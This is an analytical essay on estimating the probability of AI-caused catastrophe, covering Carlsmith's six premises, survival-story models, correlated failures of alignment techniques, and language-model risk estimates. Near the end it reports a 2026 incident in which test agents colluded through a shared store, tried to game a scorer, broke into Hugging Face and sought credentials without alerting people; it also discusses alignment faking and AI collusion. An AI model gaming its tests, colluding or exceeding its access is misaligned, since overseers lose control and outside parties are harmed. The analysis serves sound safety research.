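Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he considers, which he calls APS systems, have advanced capabilities, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. He gives each of his six premises a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

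| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
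| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate uses conditional probabilities, so it doesn't assume that the premises are independent. It also avoids the main error in the multiple-stage fallacy, as long as he took the earlier premises as given when estimating each probability.

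It is hard to judge a premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. For the fifth premise, this means imagining that misaligned systems have already done about a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith thinks such incidents would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, which would make the problem less likely to grow. But the damage would also be evidence that developers had released systems they could not control, which makes further failures more likely. Someone who judged the fifth premise on its own would miss both effects.

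Agency is part of Carlsmith's first premise, because an APS system makes and carries out plans. Every scenario in the estimate requires that premise to be true, so their total probability can't exceed the 65% he assigns to it. Fast capability gain is not one of the six premises, and Carlsmith focuses on it less than some other writers do, but he thinks it would leave people less time to learn from failures and correct them. His 40% for the fifth premise must therefore be an average over faster and slower development.

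Carlsmith includes the sixth premise because he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, and some people might not think disempowerment would do this. Anyone who counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in itself can stop at the fifth premise, where the joint probability is 5.4%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. If this is still the product of the six premises' probabilities, he must have raised the probability of at least one premise other than the first, which concerns when APS systems arrive. Raising the first to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives only 7.9%.

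Carlsmith's reviewers gave totals ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The ordinary average of those two figures is 38.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 0.08%. Carlsmith has put his own low and high figures at 0.1% and 40%. Even that range does not require extreme answers, since six premises at 32% each give about 0.1% and six at 86% each give about 40%. Someone who is generally cautious or generally alarmed could easily move all six answers in the same direction.

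### Catastrophes that do not fit the premises

Carlsmith treats an estimate built from his premises as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power even if one of the premises were false. When a critic raised this point in an online discussion, Carlsmith replied that he did not think such scenarios made up more than about half the risk. He thought premises 2 and 3 were the most likely to be false if the catastrophe happened anyway. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy one that did not look attractive.

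This amounts to a stated limit on the leak. If the other scenarios made up half the risk, the original total would double from about 5% to about 10%. Both of Carlsmith's examples still need APS systems, so they belong to the cases where premise 1 is true but premise 2 or 3 is false. Those cases have a probability of 0.65 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.44. Catastrophe would need a probability of about 12% in those cases to add another 5 percentage points, compared with 25% when the first three premises are all true.

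If the leak were that large, removing the incentives or making safe systems easy to build would only halve the danger. That size seems more plausible as the upper limit Carlsmith intended than as a best guess. The calculation also leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, because his estimate covers only systems that seek power.

### Soares's objection

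Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, gave the highest figure of any reviewer. Soares thinks that lists of steps to catastrophe get the structure backwards. In his 2022 essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he argues that a good outcome requires several things to go right. The state of the world must allow people to use AI well, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds the AI must use it well. Failure at any one of these is enough for ruin.

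Suppose each of the three has a 50% chance of going right. If they are independent, the probability of ruin is 87.5%. But a world that takes the dangers of AI seriously is more likely to manage all three. Public support played the same role in the footbridge example, and using that example's numbers here gives a 63.5% chance of ruin. That is still high, but much of the three paths' apparent force came from treating them as independent.

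Extra paths to catastrophe also can't explain the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. If APS systems have a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070, the total risk from paths that need them can't exceed 65%, however many paths there are. Soares must think these systems are more likely to be feasible by then, since he puts the risk above 77%. If he worked through Carlsmith's six premises, his probabilities would have to average about 96%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about the probabilities assigned to the premises.

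Carlsmith made a similar reply to other critics of his method. He expected that people who rejected his total would usually also reject his probabilities for the premises. He also said he had not yet heard a strong case that scenarios outside the premises account for more than two-thirds of the risk. Even if they accounted for two-thirds, his original 5% estimate would rise only to about 15%.

The objection is a useful warning about how people might read the premises. Premise 4 is that "some" deployed systems will seek power, so it already covers many possible paths. Someone who pictures a single system may estimate too low a probability. But a thousand copies of one system do not provide a thousand independent chances of failure, because they share any flaw left by training.

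### Four ways to survive

For Soares, survival requires several things to go right. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead list four ways in which humanity could survive, any one of which would be enough:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
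3. Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

These two pictures are compatible because each way of surviving has its own requirements. Surviving through a ban, for example, requires governments to agree on the danger, adopt the ban and enforce it for a very long time.

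Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. They illustrate the method with several imaginary people. The table's middle columns give each person's probability that a story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
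|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%. Her probability of destruction ranges from about 32% to 81%. They print 24% for the lower end, but 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.

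These totals are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover a few thousand years rather than the period to 2070. Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI systems hold political power while leaving people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must think that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time in the remaining cases to keep the total below 5%. They consider the strong optimist's position inappropriate because each story faces serious challenges.

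"AI Survival Stories" uses a Swiss cheese model, in which each story about how humanity survives is a layer of protection with holes in it. Survival depends partly on whether the holes in different layers are independent. The paper's formula allows for dependence because the probability that each layer fails is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Someone who uses unconditional probabilities instead will usually underestimate the risk, since dependence between safeguards makes it more likely that they all fail.

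Suppose she gives each of the four a 50% chance on its own and multiplies the failures to get 6.25%. But cultural plateau, alignment and oversight all depend on how seriously people take the danger. Say there is a 50% chance that they take it seriously, and that each of these three stories then succeeds with probability 0.8, compared with 0.2 otherwise. Technical plateau is unrelated. Each story still has a 50% chance overall, but the probability that all four fail is

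0.5 × (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³) = 0.13

or about twice her answer. If the ban fails, people probably aren't taking the danger seriously, so her probability that alignment fails should rise from 50% to 68%. If alignment fails too, her probability that oversight fails should be 76%.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the challenges facing each story are structurally independent of those facing the others, but their own discussion suggests at least one exception. They think a ban would be difficult because AI developers are in a race, and that perfect oversight would be expensive. Developers in a race have less time and money for oversight, so the race is a common cause of failure for both a ban and oversight.

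### Survival stories nobody listed

In a published reply, Dung argues that the method can overestimate the risk because it leaves out some ways humanity could survive. In his main example, many superhuman AI systems exist and people have lost control of some of them. None destroys humanity, because each is too weak to defeat the rest. Cappelen and colleagues would count this as oversight, but it hardly fits their description of people detecting and disabling dangerous systems.

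They suggest that an analyst could add a category for other survival stories. Dung doubts that this catch-all would help, since people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Broadening the definition of oversight has the same weakness, because it affects the estimate only if the person giving the probability considers the new cases.

Leaving out a story inflates the risk estimate less when that story depends on the same factor as the others. A fifth story with an independent 50% chance would halve the moderate optimist's risk, from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the fifth story also depended on people taking the danger seriously, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it would reduce the 13% only to about 10%, because if the first four have failed, people almost certainly aren't taking the danger seriously.

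A list of routes to catastrophe has the opposite weakness, because leaving out a route makes the risk look too low. Dung therefore treats estimates from survival stories as upper bounds and estimates from destruction stories as lower bounds, and recommends using both. If a person's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. For example, nobody can consistently accept both Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070 and the strong optimist's estimate of 0.01% over thousands of years.

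These bounds hold only if the probabilities on each list are right. Carlsmith's 5% could be too high even as a lower bound if he overestimated the probability of one of his premises. Agreement between the two methods can also be misleading. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard will give a high probability to Carlsmith's third premise and a low probability to survival through alignment, so a single mistaken opinion could make both figures too high.

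Dung also suggests adding up the probabilities of several destruction stories, each conditional on the failure of the ones before it, to avoid double-counting. For example, two of the footbridge's flood routes each have a marginal probability of 0.30. If the first fails, there was probably no flood, so the chance that the second succeeds falls to 0.107. The total is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.107, or 0.375, which matches the result from the route formula.

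### Alignment techniques that fail together

Developers could combine several alignment techniques, hoping that at least one works. Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, and a disaster that occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, and the other nine techniques add no protection to the first.

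Even an unlikely common cause would make the estimate that assumes independence far too low. If there is a 1% chance of some condition under which all ten fail, the probability of disaster is at least 1%, which is a hundred million times that estimate.

To look for such conditions, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven failure modes. Three of the techniques train a system on feedback: from people, from another AI that follows written principles, or from a weaker supervisor whose pupil is meant to surpass it (weak-to-strong generalisation). The others are:

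- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a system that correspond to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no agency
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker systems and uses the results to train a stronger one.

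The table below summarises their analysis. "Perhaps" marks cases that they call unclear or describe inconsistently.

| Failure mode | Techniques exposed to it |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | The three feedback techniques and debate; perhaps Scientist AI |
| Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | The three feedback techniques and representation engineering; perhaps iterated amplification |
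| Training on a narrow harmful task makes a system behave badly in general | The three feedback techniques and debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | The three feedback techniques and debate |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate; perhaps Scientist AI and iterated amplification |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI and iterated amplification; perhaps debate |

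The three feedback techniques share five failure modes, so using all of them may provide little more protection than using one. They are also the easiest to fit into current training methods. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since debate can expose a system pretending to be aligned and representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. Both techniques still share the first failure mode in the table. Dung and Mai also recommend that researchers often favour a technique that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that shares its failure modes with other techniques.

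These marks don't measure correlation. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, which is much weaker than certain failure. They call the analysis exploratory and don't consider safeguards such as monitoring or testing, which might fail for different reasons. Developers also might not be able to use all seven techniques on the same system.

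The second row of the table matters for any estimate that combines routes with safeguards, because a sudden jump in capability would make some routes to catastrophe more likely and could also defeat four or five of the seven techniques at once. An analyst who estimates the routes and the safeguards separately, then multiplies the results, would miss this connection.

### Earlier maps of the routes

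Several earlier projects tried to set out the whole structure of the risk. In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a model that uses fault trees to show how an AI system might become superintelligent and cause a catastrophe. A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and works back through its possible causes. It has an AND gate where several causes must occur together and an OR gate where any one is enough. A fault tree can account for shared premises if the analyst recognises that the same cause appears in several branches. If she treats each appearance as a separate event, her calculation again assumes that the branches are independent.

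Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) argues that an AI system could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe in many ways, and that refuting one scenario does not refute the others. This is a good reply to a critic who attacks only the scenario in which one system quickly gains overwhelming power, but a weaker one to someone who doubts a premise that many of the scenarios need, such as agency.

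The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published a summary report in 2022, drew a network of the claims on which researchers disagree and how those claims affect each other. This resembles a Bayesian network more closely than a list of scenarios does, because one claim can influence many others. The project mainly mapped the debate, and such a network gives a probability of catastrophe only after someone has estimated how each claim depends on the claims that influence it.

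In a 2021 survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance how likely several scenarios were, assuming that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened. The respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely.

Answers of this kind divide up the risk without giving its total or showing which premises the scenarios share. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 10% and attributes 60% of it to scenarios involving agency. If she learns that AI systems will never have agency, her total should fall to about 4%, provided that this doesn't affect the other scenarios. If she learns that they certainly will, the change depends on how likely she thought agency was, which can't be worked out from the shares. Had she given it 50%, the risk from the agency scenarios would double from 6% to 12% and her total would rise to 16%.

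### Risk models in 2026

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current quantitative models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at the others too. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts about catastrophic misuse of AI and some kinds of loss of control.

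Accounting for dependence takes more work as a model gains parameters. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as an argument for models with few parameters. A common cause also reduces the work, because the analyst can estimate how each parameter depends on a single variable, such as the system's general capability, instead of estimating the correlation between every pair.

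Assuming independence can cause two opposite errors in the same model. Suppose there are five attack scenarios, each with five necessary steps, and every step has a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, each scenario has a 3.1% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 15%. Now suppose the steps depend on whether AI systems are generally capable enough, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each step has a 90% chance of success if they are and a 10% chance if they are not.

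| What the analyst allows for | One scenario succeeds | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No dependence | 3.1% | 15% |
| Dependence between the steps of each scenario | 29.5% | 83% |
| Dependence between steps and between scenarios | 29.5% | 49% |

Dependence between the steps of a scenario makes that scenario more likely, while dependence between scenarios makes it less likely that at least one occurs. Here the first effect is larger, so a model that assumes full independence gives less than a third of the correct figure. Correcting only for dependence between steps would make the estimate too high.

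Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover a limited set of scenarios. They recommend building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and think that agreement between the models should increase confidence. But as in robustness analysis, agreement supports a result only against changes in the assumptions that differ between the models, and all the models may share the assumption of independence.

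Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out how the probabilities should fit together but do not estimate any of them. They distinguish a civilisation-scale catastrophe from its permanent result, which could be human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Their main equation is

P(permanent result) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent result | catastrophe) + P(permanent result without such a catastrophe)

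The last term works like a leak. It includes futures in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back, without any disaster.

The equation is true by definition and does not require independence. The paper keeps separate scores for misaligned AI, misuse, failures within organisations and competitive pressure. It does not combine them into one number because the four can overlap and influence one another. It also avoids multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access in one general formula. Such a formula would give zero risk in a world without autonomous AI, although people could still misuse systems with little autonomy. Using it would be the same mistake as marking every argument in a premise table as dependent on agency.

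Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a good safety measure can appear to make recovery less likely. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, with an 8% chance of one from which humanity would recover and a 2% chance of one from which it would not. A new measure cuts these to 3% and 1.5%. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe falls from 80% to 67%, even though the risk of a permanent loss falls from 2% to 1.5%. Anyone who updates only one factor in the equation after a policy change could therefore get the wrong answer.

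### Estimates from language models

The largest recent set of new estimates comes from AI systems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Each model answered several times.

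| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

If the models were independent and unbiased sources, their average would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points and a 95% interval from 9.6% to 10.8%. But Kauk says the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, including published expert surveys. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and may have relied on such sources in others without mentioning them.

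The test that Dietrich and List applied to juries leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the true risk is 1% and 240 models have produced estimates of about 10%. We would still expect the next model's estimate to be about 10%, so the models must have something in common besides the truth. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, all 241 together provide about as much information as two independent sources. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, they would provide about as much as ten.

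Nobody can work out that correlation from the answers alone, because an error that affected every model equally would move all the estimates together and leave the spread unchanged. The narrow spread therefore shows that the models agree, but not that they are accurate. Models released after early March 2026 agree with each other more closely than older ones do. This could be because they share more training data, or because they are all getting better at the question.

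Other results are harder to explain as simple repetition. A typical model's estimate rises from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk raises the possibility that the higher estimates reflect information these models have about their own abilities, but stresses that the data do not show this. More capable models may just be better at reproducing what people have written about AI risk.

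Averaging the models' 10% with the researchers' figures as if they were independent sources would also be wrong. The models' training data may have included the published results of the researchers' survey, in which case the average would count the researchers twice. The two groups also share many arguments, and any premises those arguments have in common.

Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that language models used in place of human experts are the same kind of system as those being assessed. A model that recognised it was being tested and hid dangerous goals would have a reason to give low estimates. A low estimate is therefore weaker evidence of safety for someone who takes deception seriously as a route to catastrophe.

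The models' estimates could provide some separate evidence if they depended on facts that the human respondents did not have. Kauk suggests testing whether a model's estimate follows its measured capabilities, and whether the estimate stays the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. A model that passed the second test would not be copying those estimates, but it could still have learned the arguments behind them.

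## A worked estimate with agency and fast capability gain as shared premises

This estimate applies the route formula to AI catastrophe, with agency and fast capability gain as the shared premises. All its inputs are illustrations, not forecasts. Agency here means only pursuing goals over many steps. Whether those goals are harmful is a separate question that affects the probability of each route.

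The probability that AI systems have agency is 0.8. The probability of fast capability gain is 0.5 if they do and 0.2 if they don't, because systems that can do research on their own might speed up the development of their successors. The overall probability of fast gain is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.44.

Two people accept these figures but disagree about how dangerous AI agents would be. The table gives each person's probability for each route, assuming the premises that route needs are true.

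| Route | Premises it needs | Low-risk view | High-risk view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid takeover by misaligned AI agents | Agency and fast gain | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Gradual loss of power to misaligned AI agents | Agency | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Conflict driven by a race between AI agents | Agency and fast gain | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Human misuse of AI | Neither | 0.03 with fast gain, 0.01 without | 0.03 with fast gain, 0.01 without |

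In the conflict route, AI agents acting for rival countries or companies escalate a dispute faster than people can stop it. Misuse can happen without agency or fast capability gain, but fast gain makes it more likely by leaving less time to build defences.

### Calculating the totals

With two premises there are four combinations, as there were for the flood and the bridge inspections. If both premises are true, all four routes are possible, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

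- low-risk view: 1 − 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.295
- high-risk view: 1 − 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 0.930

With agency but no fast gain, only gradual loss of power and misuse remain:

- low-risk view: 1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.109
- high-risk view: 1 − 0.40 × 0.99 = 0.604

Without agency, only misuse is possible. Multiplying each result by the probability of its combination gives the contributions to the total.

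| Agency | Fast gain | Probability of combination | Catastrophe, low-risk view | Contribution | Catastrophe, high-risk view | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 | 0.295 | 0.118 | 0.930 | 0.372 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 | 0.109 | 0.0436 | 0.604 | 0.2416 |
| No | Yes | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0012 | 0.03 | 0.0012 |
| No | No | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.01 | 0.0016 |

The total is 16.4% in the low-risk view and 61.6% in the high-risk view.

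Someone who treated the routes as independent would start from their marginal probabilities. In the low-risk view, these are 0.06 for rapid takeover (0.4 × 0.15), 0.08 for gradual loss of power (0.8 × 0.10), 0.02 for conflict (0.4 × 0.05) and 0.0188 for misuse (0.44 × 0.03 + 0.56 × 0.01). The total is then

1 − 0.94 × 0.92 × 0.98 × 0.9812 = 16.8%

In the high-risk view, the first three marginal probabilities rise to 0.28, 0.48 and 0.16, and the total is

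1 − 0.72 × 0.52 × 0.84 × 0.9812 = 69.1%

### Why the correction is larger in the high-risk view

Assuming independence overstates the total by 0.4 percentage points in the low-risk view and 7.5 in the high-risk view, although the premises have the same probabilities in both. The difference comes from how often routes succeed together. In the low-risk view, rapid takeover and gradual loss of power both succeed with probability 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.6%, compared with 0.48% if they were independent, and both figures are too small to affect the total much. In the high-risk view, both routes succeed with probability 16.8%, compared with 13.4% if they were independent.

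The high-risk view is also closer to the ceiling, which is the total if all three agent routes were certain to succeed whenever their premises held. That total would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.014, or 80.3%, because agency might not hold. Under the same assumption, the calculation that treats the arguments as independent would give 92.9%.

### Learning that a premise holds

The same four combinations show how each person should respond to news about a premise.

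| What they learn | Low-risk view | High-risk view | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.4% | 61.6% | 45 |
| Agency holds | 20.2% | 76.7% | 57 |
| Fast gain holds | 27.1% | 84.8% | 58 |
| Both hold | 29.5% | 93.0% | 64 |
| Agency holds but fast gain fails | 10.9% | 60.4% | 50 |
| Fast gain fails | 8.1% | 43.4% | 35 |
| Agency fails | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0 |

If agency holds, the marginal probabilities of rapid takeover, gradual loss of power and conflict all rise by a quarter, because each was multiplied by the 0.8 probability of agency. Gradual loss of power doesn't require fast gain, but evidence about fast gain still affects its probability through agency. In this model, learning that fast gain holds raises the probability of agency from 80% to 91%.

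Evidence is usually weaker than this, but the effect of partial evidence about agency is easy to calculate:

total = P(agency) × total if agency holds + P(no agency) × 1.4%

Suppose both people see evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of agency. Their credence in it rises from 80% to 92%, and their totals rise to 18.8% and 70.9%.

The two people's estimates come together only if agency fails. After they learn that agency holds, the high-risk total is still nearly four times the low-risk one, and the gap in percentage points has grown. They agreed about the premise from the start but disagree about what AI agents would do, so only evidence on that question can settle the matter. The same disagreement may explain debates in which one side keeps proving that AI agents are real and the other remains unpersuaded.

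### Evidence that AI agents exist

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates an AI agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. The second figure is uncertain, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its collection that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing these figures.

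The test can no longer reliably measure the newest models. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless describes current agents as able to complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

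METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier work, so a long horizon on these tasks does not mean that an agent can do any job of that length. But completing even a tidy task of several hours requires a system to plan, act, notice mistakes and try something else, so success is strong evidence for agency as the estimate defines it.

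The June progress report treats what agents can do and whether they would attempt harmful actions as separate questions. A horizon bears only on the first, so it is not evidence that the agents have goals beyond finishing the task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 bears on both questions. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents' reasons in unusual detail.

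Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used in that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in a shared software store. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the flag for any task without doing the task.

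They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they obtained the flags. So they set out to trick the scorer, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Around 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Another, running out of its allotted resources, passed its notes to an agent with the same task and more resources left. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. This behavior would be hard to explain without attributing agency to the systems.

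The evidence that the agents had harmful long-term goals is much weaker. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and a wish to help other agents in 21. Passing a test is a narrow goal that ends with the test. The agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks but seldom how to deceive people. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes the findings, gives a typical example of the worst cases, in which an agent proposed a malicious code change under a misleading description.

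A narrow goal was enough to lead the agents to break into another company. Of the 100 sampled, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, which are useful for many purposes. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. However, one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences.

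Both people in the worked estimate could claim that this incident supports their view. The high-risk person can say that agents don't need long-term goals to seize resources and ignore limits, so the probability of takeover given agency should go up. The low-risk person can reply that the agents were trying to get a passing score and showed little sign of seeking control over anything beyond that. For her, the incident mostly confirms a premise she had already accepted.

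The 1,200 agents shouldn't be counted as 1,200 separate pieces of evidence, because most were copies of one internal model, many had impossible tasks, and all could read the same messages. Over 90% of those active on the message board before the attack quickly joined the attack, so learning that a hundred had joined would have made it very likely that the next would too. The agents shared causes besides any general tendency of AI systems to behave badly. A commenter on the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that ExploitGym was an important one, since it tells agents to hack and then gives many of them a task they can't complete.

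OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although the investigators said they had noted any omission important to their conclusions. Their remit excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The low-risk and high-risk views disagree on the second question.

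Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to work through the transcripts, though that model had produced about 5% of the activity. Another commenter quoted a footnote in which the investigators call one AI-written account of an agent's deception substantially misleading. If related models tend to excuse the same conduct, checking one model with another is less informative than it looks. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot.

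### Evidence on fast capability gain

METR's time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Part of that speedup comes from the choice of tasks, because the doubling time since 2023 is 165 days with the old task set and 131 days with the new one.

Even the faster trend would have to speed up a great deal more to produce fast gain, which might take only months. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires eight doublings. That would take about two years at the faster rate and more than four at the slower one.

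AI systems that improve AI research could have that effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different figures for the share of Anthropic's code that its AI model writes, but both report that human review has become the bottleneck. This limits what the figures imply about the speed of research. If writing code takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before.

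Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for comparing AI models, and estimate that it rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The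 product of the return to research, this effect on capability, and the effect of capability on research productivity exceeds 1 only if one more point on the index makes research more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, compared with little or no clear benefit in early 2025, when the best available Claude model scored 16 points lower. A 9% increase for each of those 16 points compounds to about a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and that research speeds up less than the tasks AI helps with. So on their figures, AI progress has not become self-sustaining. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

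This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year rather than threefold. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing twice as fast as the paper assumes but progress is no faster, the threshold rises to about 31%.

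The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. If engineers became only 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, the recent effect would be nearly 18% a point. That would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration under the paper's main assumptions. Nobody outside the company can tell from the published figures whether this happened.

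Self-sustaining acceleration would not guarantee fast capability gain. It could begin slowly, or stop when researchers ran short of computing power or data. It might also be confined to fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrower kind is more likely in the near term. A jump in software skills alone could make misuse worse, but a takeover would probably need a wider range of abilities. Fast gain could also happen without self-sustaining acceleration if companies kept adding enough computing power.

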